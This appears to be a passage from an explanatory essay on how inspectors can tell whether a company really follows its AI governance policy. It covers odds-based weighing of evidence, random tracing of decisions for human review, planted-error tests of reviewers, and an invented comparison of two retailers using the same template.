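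Marino and colleagues used only documentation to keep the benchmark simple, but they note that real assessors may also examine source code and interview staff. Brundage and colleagues say that the leading AI developers' public documents rarely give enough detail to show whether a company softened or withheld a bad test result.

### Signs that a company uses its policy

Evidence is useful to the extent that companies with a working policy are more likely to have it than companies with an idle one:

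new odds = old odds × (share of companies with a working policy that have the evidence / share of companies with an idle policy that have it)

Suppose a hospital thinks a supplier is as likely as not to follow its own AI policy, so the odds are 1. If 95% of suppliers that follow their policy can produce a signed copy, and so can 90% of those that don't, a signed copy multiplies the odds by 1.06 and raises the hospital's estimate from 50% to 51%. Now suppose 60% of suppliers that follow their policy can show that they once stopped a release at some cost, but only 5% of the others can. That evidence multiplies the odds by 12 and raises the estimate from 50% to 92%. If the supplier can't show such a case, the odds fall to 0.40/0.95, or 0.42, and the estimate to 30%. These percentages are invented, but they show why a stopped release is much stronger evidence than a signature.

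A record that the company refused, changed or delayed a deployment is convincing evidence of oversight when somebody wanted the deployment to go ahead as planned. The easiest way to fake such evidence is to record the refusal of a project that nobody wanted, or to describe a technical delay as an ethical one. The best person to confirm the record is whoever argued for the deployment. If the sales manager remembers the delay and is still annoyed about losing a customer over it, the record is probably genuine. Having no refusals proves less, particularly if the company has considered only three AI tools, or if staff know the rules and don't propose tools that would break them. An inspector should therefore ask how many requests there were as well as how many the company turned down.

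A policy that names a responsible person shows little until someone has asked that person what they can do. The job title may be a language model's guess, or may belong to a junior employee with no time for the work. An inspector could ask the person to describe the last decision they reversed, then check with the team that made it. The Department of Justice asks whether compliance staff can reach the board directly, whether the company has denied them resources and on what grounds, and how spending on their technology compares with spending on finding business. The department accepts in its guidance that small organisations need less formality. In a forty-person company, it might be enough to give the responsible person an afternoon a week and the password that switches the tool off.

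Incident and exception logs record what went wrong and when staff departed from the rules. An empty log may mean that the tool works well, that "incident" is defined narrowly, or that nobody writes anything down. A full log is better evidence, though a company could fill one with trivial or invented entries. A log can be checked against a list that the company doesn't control. If a hospital recorded and reported ten faults in its scheduling tool, and the supplier's log contains six of them, the log includes about 60% of what customers report. If the log has 12 entries from that hospital in all, the true number of faults is probably nearer 12/0.6, or 20. This estimate is probably too low, because serious faults tend to appear on both lists and minor ones on neither. The hospital could also report a small fault and track what happens to it, much as the Justice Department suggests for hotlines.

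Text specific to an AI system used to be a fairly good sign that someone had thought about the system, but a language model can now produce such text from a product brochure. Specific text is still useful because an inspector can check whether it is true. A ward clerk will know whether "The tool stops moving appointments after 6 p.m., when the theatre list closes" is true, whereas "We monitor performance" is hard to disprove. An inspector might pick three specific statements and check them with people who had no part in writing the document. A policy with no checkable statements fails this test.

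When a company revises a policy after a failure, the dates should show the incident first, then an analysis of its cause, then the new rule, then a change in what people do. The guidance calls for the same sequence, including what caused the failure and which changes the company made to prevent another. A company can fake a revision by changing a few words and the date. Companies also revise documents for reasons unrelated to learning, as the undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks show. Old versions stored somewhere the company can't edit, such as a customer's files or a web archive, will show what changed. An inspector has to look at the work done after the revision to learn whether it mattered.

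The most informative check is to compare the company's records with what an independent observer sees. New York's State Comptroller, for example, found potential violations that the city's own inspectors had missed at the same companies. A company can easily fake agreement if it arranges the visit, but this is hard if the observer chooses when to come and what to look at. It also matters who appoints and pays the observer, as with the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

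An inspector shouldn't multiply the odds for all six signs together as if the signs were independent. One diligent compliance officer could produce a good log, a specific text and a tidy set of revisions even if the company's engineers ignore them.

### Tracing decisions back to the required review

If a policy requires a person to review certain decisions, an inspector can pick some of those decisions and look for the reviews. The inspector has to draw the sample at random from the decisions themselves, for example from the system that sends out rejection emails, because someone who starts from the file of reviews will never come across a decision that nobody reviewed. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors of AI developers to set their own criteria instead of confirming results by methods that the company has selected.

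For each decision, the inspector checks whether someone reviewed it, whether the review took place before the decision had any effect, and whether the reviewer had the relevant information. Time stamps that the reviewer can't edit are better evidence of timing than a date typed into a form.

If a fixed share of decisions bypass the review, the chance that a random sample contains none of them is

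chance of finding no bypass = (1 − share that bypass the review)^(number of decisions traced)

If 10% of decisions bypass review, the chance that a random sample of 30 includes none of them is 0.9^30, or about 4%. An inspector who traces 30 randomly chosen decisions and finds a review behind each one can be fairly confident that the bypass rate is below 10%, but much less confident in ruling out lower rates.

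| Share of decisions that bypass the review | Chance that 30 traces find none | Traces needed to cut that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1% | 14 |
| 10% | 4% | 29 |
| 5% | 21% | 59 |
| 1% | 74% | 299 |

The 4% is the chance of a clean sample if one decision in ten bypasses the review, not the chance that one in ten bypasses it given a clean sample. The second probability also depends on what the inspector had reason to believe before sampling.

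One bypass among the 30 decisions disproves the statement that a person reviews every decision. It doesn't show that staff ignore the policy, since the true bypass rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 17%. The reason for the bypass is more useful than the percentage. If a recruiter skipped one review during a power cut and wrote that down, the inspector has a reason to trust the log.

Bypasses may also cluster. If they all happen at weekends, a sample of 30 might include only a few weekend decisions, so the inspector should take a separate sample from the times and places where people are most tempted to skip the review. The inspector should also spend more time on decisions that could do more harm. The OCC, which supervises national banks in the United States, points out in its framework for bank examiners (2026) that a simple program with authority to start transactions can be riskier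 than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

At 15 minutes each, 30 traces take about a day. A board can order them at any time, but a customer can usually get them only by using a right to inspect in its contract. One question in the guidance is whether a company has audit rights over its suppliers and has ever used them. A hospital that has never used such rights may itself have a programme that exists only on paper.

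### Whether the reviewer can correct the system

Completing 30 out of 30 reviews would not show that the reviews do any good. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that most people cannot do what these policies expect of them. They tend to defer to the algorithm, and when they overrule it, they often pick the wrong cases. Explaining the algorithm's output to them does not reliably help.

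Green also argues that such policies can make matters worse. A government can justify using a flawed algorithm by pointing to the person who checks it, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. Green proposes that an agency show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision, and that the proposed oversight works, before it uses either. The public could then review the agency's case.

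A signature is therefore weak evidence of control. The OCC says it prepared its framework with the help of AI and that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the content, which is more than the South African officials disclosed. There is no reason to doubt the OCC's statement, but readers can't tell from it how many errors the reviewer found or missed.

It might seem better to count how often reviewers overrule the system. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer reverses 50. If the reviewer has no real ability to spot mistakes, only about 2.5 of the reversals will fall on wrong decisions, and the other 47.5 will spoil correct ones:

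errors after review = 50 − 2.5 + 47.5 = 95

The reviewer would look active in the log despite having nearly doubled the number of errors. Reversing nothing would have done less harm, but it would have looked like neglect.

A direct test is to plant known errors among the cases and count how many the reviewers correct, along with how many correct decisions they make wrong. The test cases should be invented, so that no real applicant or patient suffers if a reviewer misses an error, and the reviewers shouldn't know which cases are tests. Comparing the tool alone, the reviewers alone, and the two together is also useful, because the combination can do worse than either. The Justice Department's question about a baseline of human decision-making suggests a similar comparison.

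Green wrote about governments, and much of the evidence on human oversight comes from experiments in which people had little information beyond what the algorithm had. A recruiter who can call an applicant, or a nurse who can see the patient, may do better. Because this depends on the job, a company should be able to show whether its reviewers do better, using results from its own staff. Reviewers with useful information still need enough time and the authority to change the outcome.

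### The same policy at two employers

Consider two invented retailers, Alder and Birch, that use the same software to score job applicants. They have also downloaded the same policy. It requires a recruiter to review every rejection before the applicant hears of it, a manager to approve each new use of the tool, and staff to log complaints and exceptions. Anyone who compares the two documents will find only the company names different. A board member or outside inspector then runs the tests, with these results:

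| Test | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Trace 30 rejections | A review precedes the email in all 30 | All 30 have a review, but 21 reviews are dated after the email |
| Ask which uses the company refused or delayed | It delayed warehouse hiring by six weeks, and the warehouse manager confirms this | None, but managers have asked for only one new use |
| Look for applicants' complaints in the log | 7 of 9 are there | None of 8 is there |
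| Plant 20 wrong scores | Recruiters correct 13 | Recruiters correct 1 |
| Ask about authority and money | The head of recruitment can switch the tool off, but has no budget for oversight | The compliance manager has a budget, but cannot switch the tool off |

The late reviews are the clearest sign of trouble at Birch. An inspector who checked only whether reviews existed would have passed both companies. Based on this sample, the true share of late reviews at Birch is probably between about 50% and 85%, so chance in the sampling can't explain them. The lack of refusals is almost no evidence of a problem, because there was only one request. Birch does better than Alder on budget, so a questionnaire about money alone would have wrongly ranked Birch higher.

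None of this shows that anyone at Birch meant to deceive. Two recruiters may have 400 rejections to review each day, and the software may send the emails at midnight whether or not they have finished. In that case, holding the emails until the review is complete would help more than a warning from the legal department. If the managers knew about the late reviews and told customers that a person checks every rejection, that is a different problem and needs a different remedy.

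Alder follows its policy, but its recruiters still missed seven of the 20 planted errors. Under the policy, they also review only rejections, so they would not notice the tool giving high scores to unsuitable applicants. More signatures wouldn't solve these means–ends problems, but a better rule or better information for the recruiters might.

### What would count against decoupling

A suspicious inspector can explain away any result, reading an empty log as concealment, a full one as failure, and a refused deployment as staged. Anyone who suspects decoupling should therefore write down beforehand which findings would change their mind.

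One promising test of whether oversight is real is whether conduct changes after the rule does. Suppose Alder's policy requires a second reviewer for applicants with foreign qualifications from 1 March. If second reviews begin to appear in the system's own records within a few weeks, the policy has changed practice. If they had already begun in January, the policy described what staff were already doing, which is also evidence that the document matches practice. If none has appeared by June, the suspected gap between the document and practice is real.

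Another sign of real oversight is that people follow the rule even when doing so is difficult. A retailer hires most of its temporary staff before Christmas, so 30 clean traces from November are stronger evidence than 30 from February. A similar test in the guidance is whether managers kept their commitments when these conflicted with business goals. It is also some evidence if staff can describe the procedure in their own words, including the parts that annoy them, because people who have only read the policy tend to repeat its phrases.

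The general claim that companies adopt template policies mostly for show can be tested in the same way. Researchers could draw a random sample of companies that use one template and trace decisions at each. If most carried out nearly all the required reviews, the claim would be wrong for that template, however similar the companies' documents were. Refusals could bias the results, since the companies that declined to take part might be the ones with the most to hide. Repeating the traces a year or two later would show whether companies that had not been doing the reviews were just slow to start. Deng and colleagues call for more long-term and on-site research into responsible AI, which could provide such evidence.

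To learn whether a rule also achieves its purpose, somebody has to measure the harm it is meant to prevent. Alder could introduce its reviews first in a randomly chosen half of its regions. Experienced recruiters who don't know the tool's scores could then reassess a sample of rejected applicants in every region. If wrongful rejections were clearly rarer where the reviews had started, the reviews would be doing some good. If there were no difference, Alder ought to change the policy, even if its staff follow it faithfully.
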